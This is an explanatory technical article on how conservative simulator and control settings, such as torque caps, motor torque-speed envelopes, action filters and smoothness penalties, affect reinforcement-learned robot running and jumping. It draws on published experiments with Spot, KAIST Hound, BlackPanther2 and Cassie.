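# Over-cautious robot behavior caused by conservative simulator settings

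## How robots are trained in simulation and why the settings are made strict

Reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error. A program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that brought higher rewards. Roboticists mostly do this in a physics simulator, because a real robot would break from falling repeatedly and because a single graphics card can simulate thousands of robots at once. The resulting controller, called a policy, is a neural network that maps the robot's observations to actions. Engineers then copy the policy onto the real robot, often with no further training.

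No simulator matches the world exactly, and training by trial and error is good at finding the mismatches. Engineers therefore make the simulator strict by capping the motors, smoothing the commands, varying the physics and ending a training run as soon as something starts to go wrong. Sometimes these measures remove only behavior that no real robot could perform, but sometimes they also produce a robot that shuffles when it could stride, or walks around a gap it could have jumped.

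In *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues (2025) distinguish two often-confused differences, one between the simulated and real environments and the other between how one policy performs in each. The second is the sim-to-real gap in the sense used here. They define it as the absolute difference between the policy's expected reward in simulation and its expected reward in reality. By this definition, a robot that stands still in both has a gap close to zero, so a small gap is not evidence that a robot is capable.

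### One control step

Spot, the four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, is a convenient example because *High-Performance Reinforcement Learning on Spot* (Miller, Yu and colleagues, 2025) gives most of the numbers used in its training loop. Fifty times a second, the policy receives 48 numbers: the body's linear and angular velocity, the direction of gravity, the commanded velocity, the angle and speed of each of the twelve joints, and the policy's previous output. It returns twelve numbers, one per joint. The software multiplies each by 0.2 and adds the result to the joint's default angle to get a target angle in radians.

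A target angle does not move a leg; torque does. The conversion is the job of the PD (proportional-derivative) controller, a simple low-level loop:

τ = Kp (θ_target − θ) − Kd ω

Here τ is the torque, θ the measured joint angle and ω the joint's speed. The stiffness gain Kp acts like a spring that pulls the joint toward the target, and the damping gain Kd acts like a shock absorber. On Spot, Kp is 60 newton-meters per radian and Kd is 1.5 newton-meter-seconds per radian. If a joint rests at its default angle and the policy outputs 1, the controller commands 60 × 0.2 = 12 newton-meters. If the joint is already moving toward the target at 4 radians per second, damping reduces the torque by 6 newton-meters.

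The target is often a position the joint never reaches. To produce 90 newton-meters of torque at a stationary joint, the policy must set the target 1.5 radians away from the joint's current position, whatever posture the robot is meant to reach. Anything that restricts or smooths the targets therefore restricts torque as well as position.

Next the simulator clips the torque to what the modeled motor can deliver. Miller and colleagues gave Spot's hips a fixed torque limit and its knees one that varies with the joint's angle and speed. The physics engine then simulates the next few milliseconds of the robot's motion, including the forces under its feet. The torque calculation runs at 200 hertz, four times for each decision the policy makes.

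Spot's policy earned reward for matching the commanded velocity and lost reward for, among other things, slipping feet, large torques and abrupt changes in its output. An episode ended after 20 seconds, or earlier if the body or a leg segment touched the ground. Over many episodes, the learning algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting slightly less. The rewards are computed entirely in simulation, so a torque that occurs only in the simulator counts as much as one that would also occur on the real robot.

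### Exploits, and the usual defenses

An exploit is behavior that earns reward in simulation by using an error in the simulated physics but fails on the real robot. A legitimate skill is behavior the real robot can perform within its hardware limits.

A real motor delivers less torque the faster it spins, a limit engineers plot as a torque-speed envelope. For comparison, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion via Refined Actuator Modeling*, trained a sprinting policy for a 36.5-kilogram quadruped in a simulator that allowed the same maximum torque at every speed. The policy came to depend on high torque at high joint speed, which the robot's motors could not supply. Real motors deliver less torque than such a policy commands. According to the paper, the legs then run short of power, the motion starts to oscillate, and the body pitches back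 and forth near top speed.

A policy can also exploit errors in how the simulator models contact. Simulated solid objects can sink slightly into each other, so a policy trained to push a peg into a hole can earn its reward by pushing the peg through the wall of the hole.

The defenses are mostly old and easy to apply. Engineers tighten the limits on torque, joint speed or joint angle. To reduce rapid changes in the motor commands, they put an action filter between the policy and the motors or add a smoothness penalty to the reward. They widen domain randomization, training across many randomly drawn values of properties such as mass, friction and delay, so that no policy can depend on one wrong value. They make contact harsher by making the ground slippery or penalizing objects that overlap. They also tighten the termination conditions, which end an episode early. *ZEST* (Sleiman, Li et al.,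 2026), a system for teaching acrobatics to legged robots, ends an episode when contact forces pass a threshold or the robot strays far from the motion it should copy.

A defense of this kind need not reduce a robot's skill. In *IndustReal*, Tang, Lin and colleagues (2023) addressed the peg problem by discarding every training episode in which the parts overlapped by more than a millimeter and scaling down the reward for the rest according to the depth of overlap. In simulated tests, the resulting policy inserted the peg in about 85 to 88 percent of trials. Without the check, success stayed below 40 percent, even counting insertions that exploited the overlap. Preventing the exploit apparently made it easier for the policy to learn to insert the peg properly.

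### Three ways to lose a behavior

Other strict settings do remove skills, and they can do it in three quite different ways.

The simplest explanation for a missing behavior is that the setting makes it physically impossible in the simulator. If a jump needs 90 newton-meters of torque at the knee and the simulated knee is limited to 70, the robot can't learn to jump, even with longer training or a bigger reward for jumping. The limit would have to be raised, and whether it should be depends on what the real knee can do, which has to be measured.

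A behavior can also remain possible but earn less reward than a safer alternative. In an invented example, clearing a gap earns 10, falling into it loses 5, and walking around it earns 4, so jumping is better on average if it succeeds more than 60 percent of the time. If the real robot would succeed 90 percent of the time, jumping would earn an average of 8.5. But if training also includes simulated worlds with icy ground and heavy payloads, and the jump succeeds only 55 percent of the time overall, the average drops to 3.25. Unless the policy can tell from its observations which world it is in, the best it can do is walk around the gap, and more training will only make it do so more reliably. Because the limits don't cause this problem, the fix is to change the reward weights or the range of simulated worlds.

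In the extreme case, a policy learns to stand still. Tao and colleagues observe that this can happen when the reward for following a speed command is small next to the penalties. Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020), in *Learning to Locomote*, deliberately produced something similar with a simulated two-legged walker. When they raised the bonus for staying upright from 1 to 5 per step, the character balanced but never took a step.

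Finally, a behavior can be possible and well rewarded but still *too hard to discover*. A policy starts out by trying random joint targets. *Too Much of a Good Thing* (Morgenstein, Masetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that on a light robot, these targets cause a fast stutter, which turns into small steps and then walking. On a heavy humanoid this goes wrong, which the paper explains with a scaling argument. If a robot is made c times larger in every dimension, the stiffness gain it needs to hold itself up grows as c⁴, because it is roughly proportional to mass times height. The torque of its motors grows with their volume, as c³. The same random nudge to a joint target therefore uses c times the share of the available torque, or twice the share on a robot twice the size. Exploration keeps running into the torque limit, and learning slows down.

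Even if the strict settings are all accurate, relaxing them for part of training and then restoring them can help. Morgenstein and colleagues first trained a policy for Apollo, a humanoid made by Apptronik, in an idealized simulator with low gains and no joint friction, delay, torque limits or speed limits. Alongside it, they trained a second network to predict the robot's next posture. They then trained a new policy in an accurate simulator and rewarded it for reproducing the predicted postures, which carried over the motion without the impossible torques. The new policy worked on the robot without further training. Their position paper covers a single case and gives no result for a policy trained directly in the accurate simulator, so the benefit of the idealized stage is unknown.

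Sleiman and colleagues compared training with and without a simulated helping force on the robot's torso, which started strong and faded to zero as the robot improved. On a set of 15 motions for a simulated Atlas, the Boston Dynamics humanoid, training without the force still worked, but it took about 20 hours to reach the level that training with the force reached in 10. Whether a motion is considered "too hard to discover" therefore depends partly on how long someone is willing to train the robot.

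In all three cases, an observer sees only that the robot doesn't jump. Reda and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Farzad Abdolhosseini, who multiplied the torque limits of simulated characters by factors between 0.6 and 1.6. As the limits fell, training got stuck in poor solutions more often, and below some threshold the characters failed to walk. That result alone doesn't show whether walking had become impossible or just hard to learn. Reda and colleagues suggest a curriculum, a schedule that starts with high torque limits and lowers them during training. If a character still walks at the end, walking is possible under the low limit.

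A strict termination condition cuts off the reward that a risky move might have earned later, so the policy has less reason to try it. It also ends the episode before the policy can practice recovering. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) raised their error thresholds by half to allow for such practice in *OmniXtreme*, a system for flips and breakdancing on the Unitree G1 humanoid. The torso could then deviate by 1.2 radians from the reference motion before the episode ended, up from 0.8.

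The diagnosis matters because permanently loosening a limit will often seem to fix all three problems, since the robot jumps again in simulation. But if the limit was accurate and the robot had failed to discover how to jump during training, a temporary relaxation would have been enough, and the permanent one lets the exploits back in.

### Strict because accurate, or stricter than the robot

From here on, a conservative setting means a simulator or control setting that engineers deliberately make stricter or harsher than their best estimate of the real robot and world. A limit that matches what the real motor can do is not conservative, even if it rules out a lot of behavior.

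*Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), a survey of two-legged robots, makes a related distinction between making the simulator more accurate and making the policy more robust through randomization and curricula. Accurate motor limits are part of the first approach. They can make a robot more capable in practice, because they keep the policy from relying on torque the motors can't deliver. Wang and colleagues found that their policy's flips were unstable on the real G1 until they trained it further under realistic motor limits. Breakdancing also needed wider randomization. Their comparison grades each skill as stable, unstable or failed and gives no trial counts, but it is evidence against a simple rule that harsher training makes robots timid.

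Some settings are deliberately conservative. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a jumping robot whose motor limits came from the manufacturer's specifications, with one exception. While training the robot to turn itself in mid-flight, the developers lowered the speed at which the motor's torque reaches zero. They knowingly gave up some speed for safety, because the legs push against almost nothing in flight and could whip around dangerously fast.

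More often, the extra strictness comes from a simplification. In *Booster Lab* (2026), a training pipeline for the Booster T1 humanoid, engineers measured how each motor's torque falls with speed, then reduced the curve to one torque limit and one speed limit per joint, taken from the point where the curve bends. For the knee, these are 60 newton-meters and 12.57 radians per second. The limits match the motor at the bend but exclude the higher speeds it can still reach at reduced torque. Sleiman and colleagues report a similar loss at Atlas's ankle, where two motors drive the joint through linkages and the available torque depends on the ankle's angle. They found that a fixed limit significantly underestimates what the ankle can deliver. Even a careful model may include a margin. Tao and colleagues, for example, assumed that their motors could use 95 percent of the available voltage.

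Such margins can make a robot use more energy, as well as keep it from jumping. In *Towards bridging the gap*, Bjelonic, Tischhauser and Hutter (2025) fitted their simulator to the quadruped ANYmal closely enough to stop randomizing the robot's dynamics. The robot then walked with straighter knees and used about 32 percent less energy per unit of distance.

Making a simulator more accurate can loosen some settings and tighten others. Miller and colleagues ran an automatic search for the simulator values that best reproduced recordings from a real Spot robot. The search raised the torque limits from 70 newton-meters in each direction to 97 in one and 109 in the other. The initial simulator had no joint friction, and the search added some, mostly in the knees. The policy trained with the new values ran at a sustained 5.2 meters per second on the real robot, compared with 3.7 for the earlier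 policy. The search changed several values at once, and the researchers also adjusted some reward weights, so the gain cannot be attributed to the torque limits alone.

The same experiment shows that a behavior can look like an "exploit" of the simulator and still be possible on the real robot. Before the refit, gaits in which all four of Spot's feet leave the ground failed on the real robot, but after it Spot ran with such a flight phase. An engineer who saw only the earlier failures could reasonably have blamed bad physics and tightened the simulator until those gaits disappeared.

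## What actuator limits do to speed and jumping

A torque limit usually costs a robot more in a jump than in a walk, because the legs have to carry the robot's weight before they can throw it into the air. Suppose they push down with a constant total force F while the body rises a distance d, from the bottom of the crouch to the moment the feet leave the ground. Gravity pulls the other way with the robot's weight, mg, so the push gives the body a kinetic energy of (F − mg)d. In flight the body rises until all of that energy has become height, mgh. Setting the two equal gives

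h = d(F/mg − 1)

where h is the rise after take-off. A robot that pushes with twice its weight over 30 centimeters rises another 30 centimeters. If an engineer cuts the force by 20 percent, to 1.6 times the weight, it rises only 18. Losing a fifth of the force costs it 40 percent of the height.

The weaker the robot is for its weight, the more the same cut hurts. With the same 30-centimeter push:

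| Leg force before the cut | Jump height | Height after a 20 percent cut | Share of height lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times the weight | 60 cm | 42 cm | 30% |
| 2 times the weight | 30 cm | 18 cm | 40% |
| 1.5 times the weight | 15 cm | 6 cm | 60% |
| 1.25 times the weight | 7.5 cm | 0 cm | 100% |

At a fixed take-off angle, the length of a jump shrinks in the same proportion as its height. An engineer who reduces the leg force by a fifth to be safe may therefore see almost no change in how the robot walks, but leave it unable to jump many gaps it could otherwise clear.

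### From leg force to motor torque

Engineers limit leg force indirectly, by limiting torque at the joints, and the force a given torque produces depends on the leg's geometry. A hypothetical 40-kilogram quadruped has two 30-centimeter links in each leg, with the hip directly above the foot. It jumps by straightening its knees from 60 to 120 degrees while pushing with twice its weight. The torque at each knee is the force in that leg times the horizontal distance from the knee to the line between hip and foot. That distance shrinks as the leg straightens, so the torque falls from 51 newton-meters at the start to 29 at take-off. Meanwhile, the knee speeds up from rest to about 14 radians per second. The robot then rises 22 centimeters.

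If the knee torque is capped at 41 newton-meters, 20 percent below the peak, only the first part of the push is affected. A robot that otherwise pushes as before loses about 14 percent of its jump height instead of 40. The later part of the push originally used less than 41 newton-meters, so if the robot applies the full 41 until take-off, it loses only about 2 percent.

Training under this cap pushes the policy toward that second strategy. Whether the real robot can follow it depends on whether its motors can still deliver 41 newton-meters at nearly 14 radians per second, which a flat cap doesn't capture. So the same 20 percent cut can be harmless or hurt performance, and it can also steer the policy toward the speeds at which the simulated motor is least realistic.

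Joint-angle limits can also cap torque through the PD controller. If the software keeps the policy's target angles within the joint's allowed range, Spot's stiffness gain of 60 newton-meters per radian means that a joint 0.2 radians from the end of its range can get at most 12 newton-meters in that direction, however strong the motor is. A jump may need a hard push in that part of the range.

Olsen, Pettersen and Alexis (2025), in *Towards Quadrupedal Jumping and Walking for Dynamic Locomotion using Reinforcement Learning*, ran into this problem with Jumper, a 14.5-kilogram quadruped. Simply clamping every target to the allowed range would have required very aggressive gains to get enough torque for a jump. Their software instead uses the joint's position and speed to estimate how soon it would break a limit, and gradually tightens the target as that moment approaches. The policy can then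 use close to the maximum torque over the whole range. To get more torque for jumping, they also let the policy set the main leg motors' targets up to 90 degrees from the default angle, compared with 60 for walking. Jumper reached heights of up to 1 meter on hardware.

The effect of an actuator limit also depends on how many tasks share it. *Towards Low-Gravity Planetary Exploration using Reinforcement Learning* capped the simulated motors at 10 newton-meters for walking and 12 for turning in mid-flight, but allowed full motor torque for jumping, so the strict walking cap did not reduce jump height. A single policy that had to both walk and jump under the walking cap would lose all the jump height that the extra torque provides.

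### When a low limit stops learning

In the torque-multiplier experiments described earlier, from Abdolhosseini's 2019 thesis *Learning locomotion*, weakened characters got stuck in poor solutions or never walked. According to Reda and colleagues, higher limits also brought higher rewards.

Abdolhosseini then tightened the limits gradually during training, and the characters reached realistic limits without losing performance. So walking was possible at those limits, and the fixed limits had only made it harder to learn. At some point, though, tighter limits would leave the legs unable to carry the body.

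Tao, Gou and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Get Up*, ran into the same problem when they taught a simulated human to stand up from the floor. Training easily settled on some form of kneeling, and they too started with a strong character and weakened it in stages.

These results don't transfer directly to robots, because a simulated character's default torque limit doesn't represent a real motor. A character that walks better at 1.6 times the default has therefore neither recovered a legitimate skill nor exploited an error. More torque isn't always better, since Reda and colleagues warn that high limits tend to produce unnatural motion. A simulated robot's torque limit should match that of its motors, which can't be described by a single number.

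### Why a flat cap can be too strict and too loose

A motor turns electric current into torque. Once it spins, it also generates a voltage of its own, the back-EMF, which opposes the battery. The faster it spins, the less of the battery's voltage remains to drive current through the windings, which is why its torque falls with speed. Shin, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Actuator-Constrained Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Quadrupedal Locomotion*, write the voltage a motor needs as

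V = (R/Kt) τ + ω/Kv

Here τ is the motor's torque, ω its speed and R the resistance of its windings. The constant Kt gives the torque per ampere of current, and Kv gives the speed per volt. The battery can supply at most V_bus in either direction. A second limit, τ_peak, reflects heat in the windings and the point where extra current starts to yield noticeably less torque. Together they give an upper and a lower bound that move with speed:

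τ_max(ω) = min[τ_peak, (Kt/R)(V_bus − ω/Kv)]

τ_min(ω) = max[−τ_peak, −(Kt/R)(V_bus + ω/Kv)]

At every step, the simulator clips the commanded torque to this range:

τ_applied = min[τ_max(ω), max(τ_min(ω), τ_commanded)]

The region between the two bounds is the torque-speed envelope.

A hypothetical motor delivers 100 newton-meters up to 10 radians per second, then weakens linearly to zero at 20. A flat cap of 100 newton-meters is accurate at low speed but allows too much torque above 10 radians per second. If the policy exploits this and the real robot stumbles, an engineer might lower the cap to 50. The simulated motor then has only half the real motor's torque at low speed, but still has too much above 15 radians per second. The new cap can weaken the push-off from a crouch and leave part of the exploit in place.

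Flat caps are common partly because the standard robot description file, URDF, stores one torque limit and one speed limit per joint, which together make a rectangular envelope. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VRA*, observe that motor engineers have long understood how voltage shapes the envelope, but robot-level control tends to reduce it to fixed torque bounds. In their hardware experiments, commands that the motors couldn't carry out caused vibration or task failure near the joints' limits. Wang and colleagues likewise consider simple torque bounds insufficient for flips and other highly dynamic motion.

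The formula above is less reliable for braking. When a motor slows a joint down, the back-EMF helps drive the current, so the formula allows peak braking torque even at high speed. Shin and colleagues count this wider braking region as an advantage of their model, since legs brake hard early in each ground contact. Zhang and colleagues use a more detailed motor model, in which a strong braking current at high speed creates an additional voltage that uses up much of the supply. In their model, braking therefore starts out weak and gets stronger as the motor slows. A simulator with the simpler formula could be accurate for push-off but overestimate the braking torque available for landing.

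### Two policies with the same simulated speed

Shin and colleagues tested their envelope on KAIST Hound, a 45-kilogram quadruped. The hip and knee motors in each leg share one unit, and moving the hip changes how fast the knee motor has to turn. The torque available at the knee therefore depends on how the hip is moving, and no pair of fixed limits can capture that. The simulator instead converts each joint's torque and speed into motor values, clips the motor torque, and converts the result back.

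The researchers trained one policy with the clipping and one without. Both reached 6.5 meters per second in simulation. The researchers also tested them on a real treadmill, raising its speed in steps of 0.5 meters per second. A policy passed a step if it kept the robot running for 10 seconds. The policy trained with the clipping passed at 6.5 meters per second and failed at 7, when the belt carried the robot backward. The policy trained without it passed at 4.5, but the robot fell at 5.

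Simulation with the right limits shows the cause. When Shin and colleagues applied the clipping to the policy trained without the envelope, its reward was unchanged below 3 meters per second, because its commands at those speeds were already within the motors' reach. Its reward began to fall at around 4 meters per second and kept falling as speed rose. Similarly, on hardware, the difference between simulated and real reward stopped growing above about 3.5 meters per second for the policy trained with the envelope, but kept growing for the other policy until the robot fell. Comparing the two policies only at a walking pace would not have revealed the effect of the motor model.

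With clipping, the policy can still command impossible torques, but training discourages it from doing so. An excessive command produces no extra torque, and the sudden change in the target still incurs the smoothness penalty, so the policy loses reward. Over training, the share of commands beyond the envelope settled at a lower level with clipping than without.

When Shin and colleagues removed ingredients one at a time, removing the motor model also reduced Hound's best speed the most. Without a reward for a symmetrical gait, which spreads the work over all four legs, the robot reached 6.0 meters per second. With its original, heavier feet it reached 5.5. These are best results from a single robot, so small differences may not mean much. But the difference of two meters per second from the motor model is large, and it begins roughly where the motor equations predict.

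### How accurate the envelope has to be

Hound compares a speed-dependent limit with none. BlackPanther2, the sprinting quadruped whose flat-cap policy pitched back and forth near top speed, also provides a comparison between a rough envelope and a finer one. Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Speed Limit of Quadrupedal Locomotion*, start from the fact that the voltage in a spinning motor has two components at right angles to each other:

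v_q = R i + Nωψ

v_d = −NωL i

The current i produces the torque, N is the number of pairs of magnetic poles, ψ measures the strength of the magnets and L is the inductance of the windings. The first line has the same form as the Hound equation: resistance plus back-EMF. Simplified models stop there and treat v_d as zero. But v_d grows with speed *and* current, so it is largest in a sprint, when a motor has to be fast and strong at once. Both components draw on the same supply:

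v_q² + v_d² ≤ (γV_bus/√3)²

where γ is the 95 percent voltage margin mentioned earlier. Any voltage that v_d takes up is no longer available to v_q, so the refined envelope is tighter at high speed than the simplified one. A further correction reduces the torque per ampere at high currents, using measurements from the real motors.

The researchers also changed how the simulator issues speed commands. A random command can require a standing robot to reach 12 meters per second at once. Their adaptive scheme keeps each new command within 1 meter per second of the robot's current speed. They then trained policies with different combinations of these changes and compared them in MuJoCo, a simulator not used in training. The last column shows how much the body pitched and rolled relative to the full method.

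| Motor model in training | Speed commands | Top speed | Body rocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refined envelope | Adaptive | 12.4 m/s | 1.00 |
| Simplified motor model | Adaptive | 11.7 m/s | 1.07 |
| Flat cap | Adaptive | 11.0 m/s | 1.21 |
| Refined envelope | Random over the full range | 11.0 m/s | 1.45 |
| Flat cap | Random over the full range | 9.4 m/s | 0.88 |
| Refined envelope | Fixed acceleration range | Training collapsed | – |

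The first three rows differ only in the motor model. The refined envelope is the most restrictive at high speed and the flat cap the least, yet the refined envelope produced the fastest robot and the flat cap the slowest. If stricter limits simply made robots more cautious, the order would be reversed. The refined envelope gave the best result because it was the most accurate, while the policies trained with the other two models had learned to rely on torque that was unavailable under realistic limits. Only the refined envelope's 5 percent voltage margin is conservative.

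Replacing the flat cap with a simplified curve accounts for 0.7 meters per second of the gain, and adding the missing voltage component accounts for another 0.7. Most developers could get the first half with little effort because, as Shin and colleagues point out, the numbers for a simple envelope are on the motor's specification sheet.

Tao and colleagues report a 31.9 percent improvement over their baseline, but that baseline lacks both the adaptive commands and the envelope. With adaptive commands in both cases, the refined envelope improves on the flat cap by about 13 percent. The baseline's low rocking figure is also less impressive than it looks, because that robot was slower and tended to tip forward when it accelerated hard.

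All of these speeds come from simulation, in a test environment that imposed realistic limits. If those limits resembled the refined envelope, the test somewhat favored the policy trained under it. Only the final policy ran on the real robot. It reached 13.2 meters per second on a treadmill and 11.65 outdoors, where it covered 100 meters in 11.67 seconds. The torques and speeds recorded in the outdoor run closely matched the simulated ones, even near the motors' limits, which is more direct evidence for the motor model than the table. The best hardware evidence comparing training with and without an envelope still comes from Hound, a different robot with a simpler envelope.

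The experiments did not include a policy trained with the full voltage, so the effect of the 5 percent margin is unknown. BlackPanther2 might have been able to run slightly faster without it.

### A sprint at 99 percent of the torque limit

If a robot runs faster in simulation after its torque limits are raised, that doesn't prove the real robot can run that fast. A humanoid from the company Noetix Robotics shows why.

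Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Push the Limit*, trained the 1.8-meter-tall robot to sprint and to lean into turns. On an athletics track it ran 100 meters in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 meters per second. At the highest speed they tested on hardware, the motors that swing the hips and knees worked at about 99 percent of their torque limits, and those at the ankles at about 90 percent. When the researchers relaxed the limits in simulation, the robot could run faster, though they don't report by how much.

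The simulation result is good evidence that torque is the bottleneck, but not that conservative limits kept the robot from learning a skill it could have used. The real joints were already close to their torque limits, so the faster sprint would need stronger motors. If the simulated limits had been set at 80 percent of what the motors could really do, raising them would also have increased the simulated speed, but the real robot might well have been able to use that extra speed. The two cases look the same in simulation, so distinguishing them requires comparing the simulated limit with the motor's real limit.

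The hardware offers some indirect support for the torque explanation. For the timed sprint, Huang and colleagues used a version of the robot with the same motors that weighed 60 kilograms instead of 70. This raises the torque available per kilogram by about a sixth, which effectively relaxes the torque limit on a real robot. The 70-kilogram version ran stably at a commanded speed of 6.5 meters per second, but nobody measured its speed over the ground, so the two versions can't be properly compared. A second humanoid, which weighed 40 kilograms and had smaller motors, averaged 4.55 meters per second with the same training method and also reached its torque limits at top speed.

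A margin written into the reward may not restrain a robot either. The training reward penalized torques above 90 percent of the limit, or 80 percent at the hips' main swing joint, but the penalties had small weights and the robot still reached 99 percent. Attributing timid behavior to a conservative-looking line in a configuration file therefore requires recorded torques showing that the setting restrained the robot.

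The motor's own limit is also less fixed than the figure of 99 percent suggests. Shin and colleagues describe peak torque as a recommended value that protects the windings from burning out. Because heat takes time to build up, a motor may tolerate a torque for the fraction of a second that a jump lasts but overheat if it repeats that torque throughout a sprint. A peak-torque limit chosen for sustained running could thus be accurate for running but conservative for a single jump. The speed-dependent part of the limit also depends on the software that drives the motor. Tao and colleagues suggest widening the envelope without new hardware by using flux-weakening, a way of controlling the current that lets a motor spin faster on the same voltage.

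A limit at one joint can also affect another. In simulations without the accurate envelope, Tao and colleagues found that relaxing the limits at BlackPanther2's hips improved the working conditions of its knees. When a knee performs poorly, the limit to raise might therefore be the hip's rather than the knee's.

Keeping some torque in reserve is still sensible because a robot may need it to recover from a push. Huang and colleagues pushed their simulated humanoid as it ran, 50 times in each direction at each speed, with each push suddenly changing its velocity by 1 meter per second. At commanded speeds of 1.0 and 5.5 meters per second, it recovered every time. At 6.5 meters per second, it recovered from 56 percent of the backward pushes and 72 percent of the sideways ones, which the researchers attribute to the lack of spare torque.

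Lowering the torque cap in training is a poor way to create that reserve, because it limits the torque for recovery as well as for sprinting, and the policy never trains with the torque it would need to catch itself. Commanding a lower speed leaves the full torque available for recovering from a stumble. In these tests, reducing the commanded speed by 1 meter per second was enough for the humanoid to survive every push.

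## What action filters and smoothness penalties do to fast movement

An action filter or a smoothness penalty restricts how quickly the policy's commands can change, whereas a motor limit restricts how much torque a joint can get. Engineers need such a filter or penalty because a simulated motor often follows any command instantly, and training produces policies that exploit this. *Multi-expert learning of adaptive legged locomotion* (Yang, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) describes the typical exploit as abrupt, jerky motion that no real motor can reproduce. But a jump also needs an abrupt change of command, so a measure aimed at jitter might weaken the jump too.

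### What a low-pass filter takes away

The simplest action filter blends each new joint target with the previous filtered one:

y_t = (1 − λ) y_{t−1} + λ u_t

Here u is the target from the policy, y is the target that reaches the PD controller, and λ is a number between 0 and 1. A smaller λ means heavier smoothing. If the updates are frequent, the filter behaves like the continuous equation

T dy/dt = u − y, with T = 1/(2πf_c)

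where f_c is the cutoff frequency. If u is a sine wave of frequency f, then y is a sine wave of the same frequency, but smaller and later:

gain = 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)²)

delay = arctan(f/f_c) / (2πf)

For slow movements the arctangent is almost equal to f/f_c, and the delay reduces to 1/(2πf_c).

In *Reinforcement Learning for Versatile, Dynamic, and Robust Bipedal Locomotion Control*, Li, Peng and colleagues (2024) used a Butterworth filter with a 4-hertz cutoff on Cassie, a 31-kilogram two-legged robot. The Butterworth filter is a standard design that comes in several orders. The first-order version is the filter above, and at this cutoff it delays low frequencies by 40 milliseconds. The second-order version cuts off more sharply, with a gain of 1/√(1 + (f/f_c)⁴), and delays low frequencies by √2/(2πf_c), or 56 milliseconds.

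| Frequency of the command | First-order: share passed | First-order: delay | Second-order: share passed | Second-order: delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 40 ms | 100% | 56 ms |
| 2 Hz | 89% | 37 ms | 97% | 60 ms |
| 4 Hz | 71% | 31 ms | 71% | 63 ms |
| 8 Hz | 45% | 22 ms | 24% | 47 ms |

In a fast run, a foot may be on the ground for only about 100 milliseconds. A delay of 40 milliseconds takes up two fifths of that time, and a delay of 56 milliseconds takes up more than half. On Spot, as described earlier, producing 90 newton-meters at a stationary joint requires a target 1.5 radians from the joint's current position. If the policy suddenly commands that target, the torque after 50 milliseconds is only 64 newton-meters with the first-order filter and 38 with the second-order filter.

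The filter slows only the target, though. The PD controller still responds to the measured joint angle and speed, 2,000 times a second on Cassie, so a leg that hits the ground still yields like a spring and damper. Only the policy's changes to that response arrive late.

### Training with the filter, or adding it afterwards

If the filter is present during training, the policy can learn to work around part of the delay. Rearranging the filter equation gives the command it needs to send:

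u = y + T dy/dt

While the filtered target is moving, the command has to be ahead of it. To bring the filtered target to a given point within 50 milliseconds, the policy can command a point 1.4 times as far away, or 2.4 times as far with the second-order filter, and then move the command back.

A policy can also start the push early, except when the robot gets an unexpected shove. Cassie's policy receives a preview of the motion it should copy, roughly 30, 120 and 210 milliseconds ahead. It also receives a two-second record of its own outputs and the robot's movements, which according to Li and colleagues helps it identify the behavior of the whole system, including the filter. But the network's average output stays within the motor's range of angles, so the policy has little room to overshoot near the end of that range.

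A filter added only on the real robot introduces lag that the policy never trained with. The policy has learned how much push each command produces, but with the filter the push arrives later and weaker. With the second-order filter, a correction meant to damp a 4-hertz wobble arrives a quarter of a cycle late and doesn't damp it at all. An engineer who sees the robot wobble might make the filter heavier, which adds more lag.

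Xie, Da and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, nevertheless used a deployment filter successfully on Laikago, a quadruped from Unitree. They describe it as weak, with λ = 0.2 and a new target every 4 milliseconds. The low-frequency delay of such a filter is the update interval times (1 − λ)/λ, which is 16 milliseconds. The cutoff is about 10 hertz. (The paper gives 62.5 hertz, which matches the same cutoff in radians per second.)

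In simulation, Xie and colleagues' policies kept the robot upright with up to about 17 milliseconds of added latency. On the real robot, the filter added 16 milliseconds, yet the robot could still take another 16. This may be because the researchers had also sped up the target updates, from one every 26 milliseconds in training to one every 4 on the robot. A target held for 26 milliseconds is on average 13 milliseconds old, compared with 2 for one held for 4, so the faster updates recovered about 11 of the filter's 16 milliseconds. These tests covered trotting and pacing, and the researchers expected more trouble with running and jumping.

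Yang and colleagues trained a policy for the quadruped Jueying with a first-order filter meant to imitate the limited response of real motors. Such a filter is conservative only if the motors can follow faster commands than it lets through. The cutoff in training was 5 hertz, about three times the 1.67-hertz rhythm of the robot's trot. On the real robot they lowered it to 3 hertz for safety, a conservative setting that the policy had not been trained with. This raised the filter's delay at low frequencies from 32 to 53 milliseconds.

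This hardly matters for a trot. At 1.67 hertz, the lower cutoff shrinks the commands by a further 8 percent and delays them by another 18 milliseconds, or 3 percent of a stride. Jueying trotted over foam mats and scattered bricks and got up after falls. But the same 18 milliseconds would be nearly a fifth of a 100-millisecond push, so a filter that works for trotting may be too slow for sprinting.

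### Cassie learned to jump better with the filter

An action filter can also help a robot learn fast movement. Li and colleagues trained one policy to make Cassie jump in place with the 4-hertz filter and another without it, keeping everything else the same. Both learned to jump, but the one without the filter ended with a much lower total reward because the learning algorithm had trouble removing high-frequency jitter by itself.

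Total reward included terms for low foot impact, low torque and low joint acceleration, so a jittery policy could have lost reward on those terms while jumping just as high. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that the filter limited the jump. With the filter in place, the real Cassie later jumped 1.4 meters forward from standing, landed 44 centimeters above its starting height in another jump, and ran 400 meters in 2 minutes 34 seconds.

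Without a filter, the researchers would have had to give more weight to the smoothness terms in the reward, which they saw as risking timid behavior. If those terms weigh too much, the robot can easily learn to stand still, because standing still is perfectly smooth. A filter adds no reward for standing still, and it only slows a jumping robot's commands somewhat.

The weights suggest that the timing of smoothing matters too. For walking, the reward for keeping successive actions similar had a weight of 3. For jumping, the weight was zero in the first stage of training, then rose to 10 once the robot could jump in place and had to learn to reach different targets. That was higher than for walking or running, so strong smoothing was evidently compatible with jumping once the robot had learned how. Other weights changed at the same time, so this doesn't isolate the effect of the schedule, but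 it fits the idea that the jump was too hard to discover under the full penalty.

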